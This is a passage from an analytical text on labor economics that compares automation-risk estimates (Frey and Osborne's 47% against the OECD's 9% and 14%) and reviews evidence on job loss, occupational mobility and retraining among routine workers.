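Some evidence supports the indicator. It classes assemblers, hand packers and bank tellers as highly routine, as most economists would. Marcolin and colleagues also found that industries with a larger share of workers in computing and engineering functions had fewer people in high-routine occupations, other things being equal, as one would expect if computers replace routine work. But this result is for the high-routine group as a whole, so it could come from tellers and packers alone, without any effect on carers or guards.

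A question about written instructions would be a better test of routine work than one about freedom. The German surveys come closer to this by asking whether someone prescribes the work in every detail, since detailed instructions at least show that someone has tried to write the rules down. Haslberger left autonomy out of his routine index. He combined questions about repetitive and monotonous work with one on whether the job involves meeting precise quality standards, which he took as the sign of codifiable work. But work done to precise standards is not always codifiable. A violin maker can know what a good violin sounds like without having a set of rules for making one.

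## From 47 percent to 9 percent: re-estimating automation risk from workers' answers

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Three years later, economists at the German research institute ZEW combined their scores with American workers' answers to PIAAC and got 9%. In 2018 an OECD paper put the share at 14% across 32 countries. All three estimates rest on the same expert judgments about just 70 occupations, so they differ because of how the researchers used those judgments.

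### How 70 judgments became 47%

For *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne used O*NET's descriptions of 702 occupations covering 97% of US employment. With a group of machine learning researchers, they read the task lists for the 70 occupations they felt most confident about and judged whether up-to-date computer-controlled equipment could do the work, given enough data. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought machines could do all its tasks, and a 0 otherwise.

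To score the other 632, they picked nine O*NET ratings for things that machines still found hard, which they called engineering bottlenecks:

- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and working in cramped spaces.
- Creative intelligence: originality, and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence: noticing how others react, negotiating, persuading, and caring for people.

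Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model to predict the 70 labels from the nine ratings, and used it to estimate every occupation's probability of being automatable. To check the model, they trained it on half of the labels and used it to predict the other half, repeating this 100 times. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time.

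Finally, they added up employment by probability. Occupations with a probability above 70% employed 47% of workers, those below 30% employed 33%, and those in between 19%. A score of 70% means the model estimates a 70% chance that the occupation is fully automatable, not that machines could do 70% of its tasks.

The model's classifications sometimes differed from the labels it was trained on. The people who trained it had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the model classified them as automatable. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, wrote that the model "was proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened. This is weak evidence, because a restaurant can do without table service even if no machine can do everything a waiter does.

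In the same article they insisted that the 47% "wasn't even a prediction" and that they had given no timeline. The 2013 paper did say it was not trying to forecast changes in the mix of occupations. But it also said that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", and that readers could treat the probabilities as a rough timeline. Readers who took the 47% as a forecast of job losses were wrong, but these statements about timing made that mistake easier to make.

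### Bottlenecks instead of rules

Frey and Osborne kept the production function of the 2003 study by Autor, Levy and Murnane, but replaced routine labor with labor "susceptible" to computers. The 2003 study treated a task as safe from automation unless someone could write down its rules. In 2013, Frey and Osborne reasoned that a machine with enough data could learn a task from examples, so they treated tasks as at risk unless they involved a bottleneck. They therefore counted two of the 2003 study's examples of non-routine work, driving through city traffic and reading handwriting on a check, as automatable, and put most transport workers at high risk.

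The 2003 study also used finger dexterity to measure routine manual work, which computers could take over, while the 2013 study used it as an obstacle to automation. It was a poor obstacle, since high-risk occupations had a slightly higher average dexterity rating than low-risk ones, at 40 against 36. Average originality ratings were 32 for high-risk occupations and 51 for low-risk ones, so the creative and social ratings probably did most to separate the two groups.

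Counting routine tasks gives a much lower figure than 47%. Mihaylov and Tijdens classified tasks one by one and found that at least 70% of tasks were routine in 16% of occupations, which made up about 11% of Dutch employment. The 11% doesn't confirm the later estimates of 9% and 14%, though it is close to them, because the 70% threshold is a share of tasks, not a probability.

### The 9% estimate

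*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people in the same occupation do different tasks. For example, Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% risk and retail salespeople a 92% risk, but in the Princeton survey only 24% of the clerks and 4% of the salespeople did their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. These figures show that the jobs involve other people, but not that this protects the jobs from automation.

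Arntz and colleagues made their estimate in four steps:

1. They attached Frey and Osborne's scores to the American workers in PIAAC. The US data gave only broad occupational groups, so each worker could belong to several of the 702 occupations and received all the possible scores.
2. They used a regression to predict the score from what workers reported. The predictors included about 25 tasks, which the researchers converted from frequencies into rough shares of working time, as well as education, test results, income, age, sex and firm size.
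3. For each worker, they gave more weight to the possible scores closest to the prediction. Then they ran the regression again, and repeated this until the weights settled.
4. They used the final equation to predict a risk for each worker and counted the workers at 70% or above.

The estimated share was 9% for the United States, where the average risk was 38% and the median 35%. Applying the American equation to workers in 20 other countries gave shares from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Austria, Germany and Spain.

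Workers had a lower predicted risk if they spent more of their time influencing people, giving presentations, reading books or programming. Selling and using the hands or fingers raised the predicted risk, although tasks that are bottlenecks to automation should lower it. Less educated workers were at much higher risk. In the United States, 44% of workers with only lower secondary schooling were at high risk, compared with 1% or fewer of those with a university degree.

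Arntz and colleagues noted that their 12% estimate for Germany was close to the 13% of employees in a German government survey who thought a machine was likely to replace them. But the employees were guessing what would happen to their jobs, while the estimate is about what technology could do, so the match may be a coincidence.

### The 14% estimate

In the OECD's *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini tried to stay closer to the original experts' labels. Quintini explains in the slides *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (2019) that they used PIAAC's Canadian sample because its detailed occupation codes let them find people in the occupations the experts had labelled. They then chose PIAAC questions that resembled the bottlenecks, estimated how the answers related to the labels, and used the result to predict the risk for workers in other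 countries.

| | Frey and Osborne | Arntz and colleagues | Nedelkoska and Quintini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model had to predict | Yes-or-no labels | Frey and Osborne's scores | Yes-or-no labels |
| What it used | Nine O*NET ratings | Workers' tasks, education, income, sex and more | Workers' answers on tasks resembling the bottlenecks |
| Where it was fitted | US occupations | US workers | Canadian workers |
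| Who got a score | Each occupation | Each worker | Each worker |
| Share above 70% | 47% (US) | 9% (US) | 14% (32 countries) |

The 14% amounts to more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). The share ranged from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia. Risk fell steadily as wages rose, whereas routine work is usually described as concentrated in the middle of the pay scale.

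The estimates leave out one bottleneck, caring for people, because PIAAC does not ask about it. Quintini warns in slides that the estimates may be too high "at low end", and this gap is a likely reason. A care assistant who rarely negotiates or solves complex problems would look easy to automate.

### Do jobs within an occupation differ that much?

Arntz and colleagues attribute the drop from 47% to 9% to the variety of tasks within occupations. The fairest comparison is in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), where they reported a fall from 38% to 9% with other things held equal. An article from the think tank Policy Network explains that the 38% comes from using Frey and Osborne's approach of scoring whole occupations. The gap between 47% and 38% must therefore have other causes.

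Osborne and Frey doubt that differences in tasks within an occupation matter much. They argue that a cashier or taxi driver does essentially the same job everywhere, and that companies simplify work to suit a new machine. Farm laborers in 1900 did somewhat different tasks depending on soil and weather, but in rich countries nearly all of them ended up using tractors.

The Princeton survey contradicts the first argument, at least for occupations in general, because routine scores varied widely among similar people in the same occupation. The second argument is stronger, because workers who do different tasks may still have jobs that an employer could reorganize and automate equally easily.

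The re-estimates can't show whether one bookkeeper's job is harder to automate than another's, because the experts labelled only whole occupations. In the regressions, for instance, occupations whose workers give many presentations had lower automation scores. Arntz and colleagues then assigned a lower risk to any bookkeeper who gives presentations, which assumes that a difference between occupations also holds between workers in the same occupation.

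Osborne and Frey also object to using personal characteristics as predictors. They ask why a self-driving car should be less likely to replace a female taxi driver with a PhD than a man who has driven for decades. If the model uses the usual logistic curve, the published coefficients imply that a man with little schooling and a 50% risk would have a risk of about 38% if he had a university degree. A woman with the same job, schooling and answers as the first man would have a risk of about 49%. The objection is therefore serious for education but trivial for sex. A degree may stand in for difficult tasks that the survey missed, but it may also lower the predicted risk of someone whose job is no harder to automate. Osborne and Frey think that leaving out personal characteristics may be why Nedelkoska and Quintini got a higher figure.

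### Why predictions bunch in the middle

The share above 70% can also fall sharply even if the jobs are the same. A regression gives people with the same answers the same prediction, roughly the average score of everyone who answered that way. Unless the answers separate the occupations well, the predictions are closer to the overall average than the original scores were.

Suppose there are ten clerks, whose occupation has a score of 90%, and ten managers, whose occupation has a score of 10%. A survey asks them only whether they often persuade people at work.

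| Answer | Clerks | Managers | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 7 | 3 | (7 × 90% + 3 × 10%) ÷ 10 = 66% |
| Yes | 3 | 7 | (3 × 90% + 7 × 10%) ÷ 10 = 34% |

Half of these workers have an occupation score above 70%, but none has a predicted risk that high, although both measures average 50%. A lower risk may be right for the three clerks who persuade people, if their jobs really are harder to automate. But the risk for the other seven clerks also fell, from 90% to 66%, only because three managers gave the same answer as they did. If the question separated the two occupations better, with nine clerks answering no and nine managers answering yes, the predicted risk for "no" would be 82%, and half of the workers would again be above 70%.

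The OECD headline figure depends heavily on the cut-off. Besides the 14% of jobs with a risk above 70%, another 32% had a risk between 50% and 70%, and the median risk was 48%. With a cut-off of 50%, the headline figure would have been 46%. Frey and Osborne's share would also have risen, but to no more than 66%, because only 19% of employment was in their middle group.

In *Back to the Future*, Lorenz and Stephany (2018) used new data to test how the choice of model affects estimates of automation risk. They asked 35 Austrian experts whether technology would replace much of the characteristic work of 100 common occupations within ten years. They then built two models from PIAAC workers' tasks and personal characteristics. One predicted yes-or-no labels for the 45 occupations on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed, and the other predicted the share of experts who said yes.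 The first model's estimates had two peaks, with many workers at high or low risk, while the second's had a single peak in the middle and put few workers at high risk. The ranking of broad occupational groups hardly changed between the two.

Lorenz and Stephany concluded that the choice of model, rather than the use of individual tasks, explains most of the disagreement between earlier studies. Their experiment supports this, since both models used workers' answers, but it overstates the effect of model choice. The yes-or-no version left out the occupations that divided the experts, which would separate high-risk from low-risk jobs more sharply under any model. The comparison also differs somewhat from Arntz and colleagues' method. The scores Arntz and colleagues were predicting were already mostly very high or very low, so their predictions probably clustered in the middle because the broad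 occupation codes and survey answers could not reproduce those extremes.

Real variety and bunching probably both contributed to the fall from 47% to 9%, but the published figures do not show how much each contributed. These studies also do not show which number is closest to the truth, because each compares one set of predictions with another, or with the experts' labels, and none compares them with jobs actually lost. Osborne and Frey point out that their model reproduced withheld labels better than the OECD's did, but that measures agreement with expert opinion, and only for the occupations that the experts had found easiest to judge.

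### What happened to employment afterwards

Quintini's slides include an early comparison of automation risk scores with regional employment changes between 2011 and 2016. Employment grew in 60% of regions, mostly in less risky occupations, and shrank in another 22%, mostly in riskier ones. So jobs were shifting away from riskier occupations in about four fifths of regions.

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (2021) covered 21 countries over roughly a decade. Employment grew in all of them. It grew by 6% in jobs at high risk and 18% in jobs at low risk. Workers with little education became even more concentrated in high-risk occupations, yet their employment rate did not fall relative to other groups, largely because the number of workers with little education fell.

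The gap between 6% and 18% suggests that the scores help predict which occupations will grow more slowly. It is weaker evidence that automation caused the slower growth. High-risk jobs tend to be low-paid and to need little education, so rising education levels or trade could have produced the same pattern. Across countries, however, the OECD found that employment grew faster where automation risk had been higher in 2012.

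In *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review of research on AI and employment, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues wrote that the AI tools of the 2010s had raised similar fears of job losses, but that widespread effects on employment had not appeared. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs to about 2033, so that period has not yet ended.

Employment figures can show whether the occupations were ranked in roughly the right order, but not which of 47%, 14% and 9% is correct, because all three describe what technology could do, not what employers chose to do with it.

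## Whether workers in routine jobs lost work

Employment counts show which occupations shrank, but not what happened to the people in them. The upstairs department at Cabot Bank lost more than a quarter of its positions, yet it got there by not replacing people who left. Researchers who follow individual workers therefore have to keep four outcomes apart:

- Employment in an occupation falls.
- People in the occupation become more likely to lose their jobs.
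- People who lose their jobs stay out of work longer, or earn less afterwards.
- People move to another occupation, for better or worse pay.

Routine workers clearly did worse than others after a layoff. It is much less certain that new technology made them more likely to lose a job, and studies of firms that adopted it mostly found no such effect on average.

### How an occupation shrinks

In an invented occupation with 1,000 clerks, 40 retire in a normal year, 80 move to other occupations and 30 lose their jobs, and employers hire 150 people to replace them. If employers hire only 100, the occupation shrinks by 5% in a year, although the clerks are no more likely to lose their jobs than before. The 50 people who would have been hired lose out, and a survey of clerks would miss them.

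Guido Matias Cortes, Nir Jaimovich, Christopher Nekarda and Henry Siu used the main US household survey to split the decline in routine employment into flows of people into and out of routine jobs. The most important changes were that unemployed people and people outside the labor force became less likely to move into routine jobs, and routine workers became more likely to leave the labor force. Much of the decline therefore came from people who didn't get routine jobs, which a study of layoffs can't detect.

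In a 2017 study, Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu also built a model in which automation lowers wages for routine work, and routine workers respond by taking manual jobs or dropping out of work. They concluded that US data fit this pattern. But Blien, Dauth and Roth point out in *Occupational Routine-Intensity and the Costs of Job Loss* (2019) that people in that model are out of work only by choice, so it leaves out anyone who wants a job at the going wage and can't find one.

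Job changes played a larger part in Finland, where *Occupational Mobility of Routine Workers* (Maczulskij, 2024) found that they largely explained the decline in routine occupations and the rise in abstract ones. Moves into unemployment or retirement also contributed to the decline of routine manual work. Low-paid, non-routine manual occupations grew mainly because young or unemployed people entered them, rather than because clerks and machine operators moved into them.

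Cortes (2016) followed individual Americans in a long-running panel survey and found that the more skilled routine workers tended to move to non-routine cognitive jobs and the less skilled to non-routine manual ones. Those who stayed in routine jobs had slower wage growth than people who stayed in other kinds of work. Because skill affects who moves where, it is hard to tell how much a move changes a worker's pay. If the most capable clerks become managers, for example, their later pay is a poor guide to what the remaining clerks would earn as managers.

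All of these researchers classed workers as routine by their occupation, so they could not count changes of task within it as moves.

### When an employer adopts new technology

The most direct evidence on whether technology puts routine workers out of work comes from firms that have just introduced it. *Technological and Organizational Change and the Careers of Workers* (Battisti, Dustmann and Schoenberg, 2024) studies such firms in Germany. Firms that changed their technology and organization reduced the share of routine jobs, but the workers who held those jobs at the time did not, on average, have employment losses or slower wage growth. They became more likely to move to more abstract jobs, helped by extra training from their employers. These findings did not hold for older workers.

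According to a VoxEU column about the study, workers moved up more often at firms in the employers' association, which in Germany means firms that recognize unions. Unions may have pushed for training, though these firms could also differ in other ways.

The task measure here is also an average for each occupation. That matters less than usual for the main result, because whether someone still has a job does not depend on how tasks are scored, but it matters more for the finding about abstract jobs, which relies on occupation codes changing when the work changes.

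ten Berge, Lippenyi and colleagues (2020) studied Dutch employers and found that jobs were less likely to end when an enterprise introduced new technology. The risk was higher for workers over about 50 and for those with more than about 12 years at the same employer. Since the comparison is by education, age and tenure, it bears on routine work only indirectly. Firms also tend to invest when business is good, which could make technology look safer for workers than it is.

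*The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) found that robot adoption raised employment and lowered unemployment most in European countries with low or average labor costs. The effects were especially large for people in routine occupations, both manual and cognitive, even though robots are the technology one would most expect to replace them. This would make sense if robots lowered costs enough to bring in new orders, which is the productivity effect in the task model.

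Ronald Bachmann and coauthors found in 2019 that German workers in more routine jobs were still more likely to become unemployed, though they didn't stay unemployed longer than other people. This finding and the results for adopting firms could both be true if firms with new machines took business from competitors, whose workers then lost their jobs. But lost business at competitors can't fully explain the decline of routine jobs, because Arntz, Genz and colleagues found in *Frontier Technology Adopters and the Aggregate Decline of Routine Jobs* that German firms adopting the newest technology contributed substantially to the decline themselves.

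### Robots and the tasks of people who kept their jobs

Even if most people stay employed when robots arrive, their tasks may change. Nikolova, Lepinteur and Cnossen (2023), in *Just Another Cog in the Machine?*, describe two possibilities. A robot may take over a routine or physical task completely, which frees the worker for problem-solving and dealing with people. They cite a case study in which pharmacists spent more time with clients after a machine began dispensing the drugs. Or the robot may do only part of the task and leave the worker with the small, dull jobs it can't yet do. In some warehouses, for example, people now do these jobs at a pace the machines set.

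To find out which is more common, they used the European Working Conditions Survey, in which workers describe their own jobs. From the 2010 and 2015 answers, they built four indices for each person, covering routine, abstract, social and physical tasks. They then matched each person to the growth in robots per 10,000 workers in their industry and country, using data for 14 industries in 20 countries.

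An industry might buy robots because its work was already changing, and the robots would then appear to have caused those changes. Nikolova and colleagues therefore predicted each industry's robot adoption from adoption in the same industry in other countries. The predicted part is less likely to reflect local conditions.

Robots made work less physically demanding, as expected. But they also made it more routine, with less intellectual challenge and less contact with other people. Highly skilled and educated workers lost the most human contact.

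This contradicts what Wolfgang Dauth and coauthors found for Germany, where most workers who kept their jobs after automation shifted into less routine and more abstract tasks. Their analysis relied on aggregate data, which don't show changes within occupations. Both findings could be right if robots moved some people into less routine occupations and made the work duller in many other occupations. Eurofound described a similar combination for European work in general.

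There are two reasons for caution. Robot exposure is measured by industry, so an accountant and a welder at a carmaker count as equally exposed. The survey also samples different people each time and includes only those with jobs. If robots led a factory to move its planners to head office, the remaining workers would report more routine work on average, even if nobody's job had changed.

"Routine" here also seems closer to monotony than to the economists' definition. Under that definition, the tasks left to workers should be less routine than the ones the robot took over, because the robot couldn't do them.

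German workers' reports don't fit the routine account well either. *Task-biased technological change in Germany* used the 2018 wave of the BIBB/BAuA survey to match employees whose workplaces had introduced new technology with similar employees whose workplaces had not. It presents the results as evidence against the idea that technology mainly replaces routine tasks.

### The closure of a car plant

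Comparing people who have lost their jobs with people who haven't is difficult, because employers choose whom to dismiss and workers choose when to leave. Suppose a factory lays off a third of its assemblers and keeps the best. Those laid off will probably struggle to find work, partly because they were weaker workers. If the same factory lays off engineers at random, a researcher who compares the laid-off assemblers with the laid-off engineers will attribute to routine work a difference that comes partly from how the factory chose whom to lay off.

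When a whole plant closes, everyone loses their job, so the employer doesn't choose whom to lay off. Oesch and Baumann (2014), who surveyed workers from five closed Swiss factories, call a closure an "ideal setting" for this reason. But a closure doesn't remove the selection from years earlier, when some people became assemblers and others engineers.

Goos, Rademakers and Röttger (2021), in *Routine-Biased technical change*, tested the routine hypothesis on individuals by surveying workers who became unemployed when a large car plant closed. They examined which of them had found a job a year and a half later. Oesch (2023), in *Employment and well-being after plant closure*, identifies the plant as Ford's in Genk, Belgium.

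Workers supplied the task information themselves, and it describes each person individually. It covers their "task competencies", so it is closer to what Autor calls a skill than to a record of the tasks someone did. That is an advantage here because a new employer cares about what an applicant can do. It also means the results aren't directly comparable with results based on how often people said they do certain tasks.

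Workers with non-routine competencies were substantially more likely to be back in work after 18 months, and so were workers with digital skills. The routine hypothesis predicts this, because a routine worker's old tasks should be in less demand elsewhere, even if the plant closed for reasons unrelated to computers.

The workers had all lost their jobs with the same employer in the same closure, so they shared much of what usually confounds such comparisons. They faced the same national economy and mostly the same local employers. A bad year in the region might have kept all of them out of work for longer, but it would explain the gap between routine workers and the others only if it hit employers of routine workers harder.

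The closure would have made it hard for any worker to find a new job. It eliminated 5,500 jobs in Limburg, a province that had already lost its coal mines in the 1980s. Eighteen months later, a regional union president told Just Auto, a news site for the car industry, that about 1,500 of the plant's workers were still unemployed. That is about 27%, but not all of the other 4,000 had jobs, because the closure agreement included early retirement.

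People who did find a job ended up with more non-routine work, but also with lower wages and less permanent contracts. In an aggregate study of occupations, their moves would look like progress because the economy would have fewer routine jobs and more non-routine ones, even though many of them had moved into worse jobs. The increase in non-routine work also doesn't show that routine workers were successfully changing fields, because people with non-routine skills were more likely to be re-employed.

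Goos and colleagues also criticize the early retirement scheme, which was based on age regardless of skills. They estimate that it significantly reduced employment among older workers with non-routine competencies, who could have found new jobs. Some older workers at Genk were therefore out of work because of the terms of the closure, which complicates the view that technology hurts older workers most.

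It is hard to generalize from a single plant, especially when thousands of people with similar experience start looking for work in one province at once. Even in a study of a closure, confidence could also explain part of the result, as it could in the Princeton survey, because people who rate their own abilities highly may do well in job interviews.

### Mass layoffs across Germany

Blien and colleagues used records of all German plants instead of individual task reports. They selected plants with at least 50 employees that shrank by 30% or more within a year, after a stable period and without later recovery. They excluded cases where many of the workers moved together to one new establishment, since these were probably reorganizations. That left 312,634 people who lost their jobs between 1980 and 2010, all aged between 25 and 50 and with three years of full-time work just before the layoff.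 The researchers followed each of them for up to six years afterward.

The routine measure is based on two questions about whether the employer prescribes the work in detail and whether the work repeats regularly. Rohrbach-Schmidt and Tiemann recommended questions of this kind in place of the lists of activities. An occupation's routine intensity is the percentage of its workers who answered "almost always" to both questions. Routine intensity averaged 13% among people in the sample, and most of the highest scores were in manufacturing occupations.

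The scores are based on answers from workers other than those who lost their jobs. Everyone in an occupation received the same score, from a survey in 1985, 1991 or 1999, depending on the decade of the layoff.

In the first quarter after a layoff, average earnings were 29% lower than in the quarter before it. Blien and colleagues tested whether routine workers lost more by estimating how the loss in each quarter varied with routine intensity. They compared occupations only within five broad groups, so machine operators were not compared with teachers. Routine workers' pay had been growing a little more slowly before the layoffs, so the researchers extended that trend forward and counted only losses beyond it.

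The table shows how much more a laid-off worker lost than another whose occupation had a routine intensity 5 percentage points lower, a typical difference between similar occupations. The first two columns of figures are in percentage points of the worker's own average before the layoff.

| | First quarter after layoff | Average over six years | Total over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | −3.08 | −1.91 | −€4,628 |
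| Days in work | −3.10 | −1.65 | −36 days |
| Daily wage | −0.39 | −0.49 | |

At first, nearly 90% of the extra loss of earnings came from being out of work and about 10% from lower daily pay. The share from lower pay later rose to about a third. The main problem for routine workers was therefore finding a job. Models in which people move smoothly from routine to other work leave out this difficulty.

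The result differs from Bachmann and coauthors' finding that routine workers did not stay unemployed longer. Blien and colleagues suggest this is because their own study covered only mass layoffs. People who become unemployed for other reasons may have quit or been dismissed for poor work, and this selection could hide an effect of tasks.

Most of these plants did not close completely, so employers might still have chosen whom to keep. But in Germany, a larger firm that lays off part of its workforce must draw up a plan that essentially ranks people by length of service, not skill. The effect was also similar at plants that laid off more than 90% of their staff and at the others, which makes it unlikely that employers' choices produced it.

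The choice of routine measure made surprisingly little difference. Blien and colleagues also built the traditional measure from the lists of activities, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.6. With the traditional measure, a typical difference between similar occupations was associated with an extra earnings loss of 3.26 points in the first quarter, instead of 3.08, and a larger total loss over six years, at about €6,070. This agreement makes the result more credible, but it doesn't validate either measure, because both could reflect something else that routine occupations have in common, such as lower demand for formal qualifications.

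Layoffs also led to large losses for routine workers in Sweden. According to *Consequences of job loss for routine workers* (2022), they lost an additional year's worth of their previous earnings compared with non-routine workers who lost their jobs, and spent 180 more days unemployed. These figures can't be compared with the German ones because they measure the gap between two whole groups, while the German figures are for a small difference in routine intensity.

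The consequences may extend to health. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Explores How Automation Could Affect Worker Health and Mortality* reports higher rates of long-term unemployment, disability and death among people in highly routine occupations. This link between occupation and health does not show that automation harmed anyone's health, because routine jobs also differ from others in pay and physical strain.

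### Moving to another occupation

In Germany, people whose old jobs were more routine were less likely to return to the same broad field and more likely to end up in a different one. Routine workers who switched started nearer the bottom of their new occupation's pay range than other switchers did. They were also less likely to take work in another county, which may have left more of them competing for the same local vacancies.

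The Swedish study found no evidence that moving to a non-routine occupation reduced routine workers' losses. In the short to medium run, those who switched seemed to do worse. This could be because experience in the old occupation is worth more than a job in a growing one. Or those who switched may mainly have been people who couldn't find similar work.

*Equalising the effects of automation?* (Dabed, Genz and Rademakers, 2025) examines why it's hard for routine workers to move to other jobs. The study uses a language model to measure how similar the tasks of any two jobs are. Only openings in the most similar jobs affected whether an unemployed person found work, and the jobs most similar to an automation-exposed job were mostly exposed too. For example, a payroll clerk could probably move into invoicing easily, but software may be reducing the number of jobs in both.

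Cortes and Giovanni Gallipoli estimated in 2018 that task-specific costs, such as the experience workers lose when they leave routine work, make up about 15% of the total cost of changing occupation. The rest could come from factors such as licensing requirements or the loss of contacts.

The way workers moved into new jobs helps explain why these results differ from those in the German firms, where routine workers moved up after new technology arrived. Battisti and colleagues followed people who still had an employer, which often paid for their training. The people in the layoff studies had to persuade a new employer to hire them for work they had never done. A move to less routine work can therefore be a promotion or a setback, depending on whether workers make it before or after they lose their job.

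### Whether US retraining moved people out of routine work

Governments often propose retraining as the remedy. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined the main US program, run under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. It used about 23 million records from 2017 to 2023, each covering one person's period in the program. Most participants got help looking for a job, and only about 5% received any retraining.

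Their "Retrainability Index" gives each period a score from −1 to 1:

index = 0.5 × wage change + 0.25 × fall in routine cognitive work + 0.25 × fall in routine manual work

Someone who leaves the program for a job with the same pay and the same routine content scores 0. The routine scores come from O*NET and are the same for everyone in an occupation.

In a random subsample, the average index was 0.05 and the median 0.01. The wage part averaged 0.11 and the two routine parts 0.01 each. With the formula's weights, wages account for about nine tenths of the average score, so the program barely moved people toward less routine work. Among participants with adequate data, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

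Even the wage gains may have little to do with the program. About 84% of participants were unemployed when they entered, and people tend to seek help when their earnings are unusually low, so many would have earned more a year later anyway. The index also leaves out people who dropped out or never found work, because it requires earnings after the program. This almost certainly makes the results look better than they were. On the other hand, the index covers only the first year after the program, and people who enter a new industry often start on low pay and catch up later.

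Employer-led programs, especially apprenticeships, had the best outcomes. But employers choose their apprentices and may choose people who would have done well without the program.

The routine scores are assigned by occupation, so anyone who returned to the same occupation scored zero for routine change, even if the new job was more or less routine than the old one. Jacobs and Canedy could have missed some of these changes, but probably not a large shift, since most people who changed occupation went to a similarly routine one.

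### Technology or something else

The studies that measured technology at the workplace found little harm to routine workers' employment on average. Large harm appeared only in studies that did not measure technology. At Genk and in the German layoffs, researchers observed that routine workers had more trouble finding new jobs and inferred that technology had reduced the demand for their work, though other causes could also have reduced it.

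Trade and offshoring are the most obvious possible explanations for the extra losses. Blien and colleagues acknowledge that the industries most affected by imports also employ a relatively high share of routine labor. But the extra losses were not confined to manufacturing, where import competition is strongest. In the first quarter, each percentage point of routine intensity reduced workers' earnings by 0.61 points in manufacturing and 0.53 elsewhere, though the second estimate is imprecise. Imports alone probably can't explain losses in both, but offshoring might, since companies can also move bookkeeping and call centers abroad.

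Per-Anders Edin and coauthors found in 2019 that workers in declining occupations suffered severe losses of income and employment, and that the size of the losses did not appear to depend on why the occupation was declining. This finding is useful for designing support for such workers, but it makes the routine measure harder to test, because researchers can't tell from the size of workers' losses whether automation caused them.

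Recessions are a less convincing explanation, at least in Europe. Rabensteiner (2025), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine Biased Technological Change In Western Europe*, compared industries that the recession after 2008 hit hard with those it hit less. In the hard-hit industries, routine employment rose relative to the others and investment fell. That fits the technology explanation quite well, since firms that stop buying equipment have less to replace workers with. In the United States, recessions have sped up the decline of routine work, and Rabensteiner attributes part of the contrast to different labor market regulation.

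Education explains some of the apparent effect of routine work. Routine jobs usually require less education, and less educated people have more difficulty finding work whatever their tasks were. Blien and colleagues estimated the effect separately by education. In the first quarter, each additional point of routine intensity lowered earnings by 0.32 points for unskilled workers and 0.50 points for people with vocational training, both less than the overall 0.62. For college graduates the estimate was close to zero, but too uncertain to exclude a sizable loss.

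Poor occupation data can make the effects of routine work and education even harder to separate. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2023) had occupations for only about half of its workers. The researchers gave the rest the average routine score of people in the same industry and detailed education category. For those workers, the score adds no information about tasks beyond what their education and industry imply, so larger losses among "routine" workers could just as well reflect education.

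## Turning task frequencies into shares of working time

When a machine takes over a task, the effect on the worker depends largely on how much of the day the task filled. O*NET and most other surveys instead record how often workers do the task.

The difference can be large. Suppose an analyst answers seven emails a day, at five minutes each, and writes one report a week, which takes five hours.

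| | Times a week | Share of occurrences | Hours a week | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 35 | 97% | 2.9 | 37% |
| Report | 1 | 3% | 5.0 | 63% |

If software took over the emails, it would save the analyst a little more than a third of the time, but a researcher who weighted the two tasks by frequency would conclude that it had taken over nearly all of this work.

In 2026, two research teams published shares of working time for hundreds of US occupations. Both started from O*NET's survey answers on task frequency, but only one tried to estimate how long each task takes.

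### From "hourly or more" to a number

O*NET asks workers whether a task is part of their job, and those who say yes choose one of seven frequencies. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, converted each frequency to occurrences per year, while Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, converted it to occurrences per working day.

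| Answer | Bouquet and Sheffi, per year | The same, per working day | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly or more | 2,080 | 8 | 7 |
| Several times daily | 780 | 3 | 2 |
| Daily | 260 | 1 | 1 |
| More than weekly | 104 | 0.4 | Below 1 |
| More than monthly | 24 | 0.09 | Below 1 |
| More than yearly | 4 | 0.02 | Below 1 |
| Yearly or less | 1 | 0.004 | Below 1 |
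| Not part of the job | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the four rarest frequencies, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues adjusted the number to the hours and weeks that people in the occupation usually work.

Both teams then averaged over everyone who answered. If 80% of workers do a task, half of them daily and half more than weekly, the average under the first scheme is 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 104), or about 146 times a year.

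The numbers assigned to the answers are partly guesswork, since "more than weekly" could mean two days a week or four. The top answer is the biggest problem because it has no upper limit, like "every day" in PIAAC. Under the two schemes, 60 phone calls a day would count as only eight or seven.

### Shares based on frequency alone

A task's share of working time is

share = (times a year × hours each time) ÷ (the same product, added up over all tasks in the occupation)

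O*NET does not record how long each task takes, so Bouquet and Sheffi assumed that every task in an occupation takes equally long. Each task's share of working time then depends only on the task frequencies. They applied this method to 12,495 tasks and, after statistical checks, kept 11,775 of them, in 661 occupations.

Farm labor contractors, for example, supervise workers 471 times a year, pay wages 343 times and take workers to their sites 116 times. With four other tasks included, the estimated shares of working time are 24%, 17% and 6%. This assumes that one round of paying wages takes as long as one spell of supervision. The survey samples are also small, so even if the assumption is right, the share for paying wages could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 32%, based on Bouquet and Sheffi's standard error.

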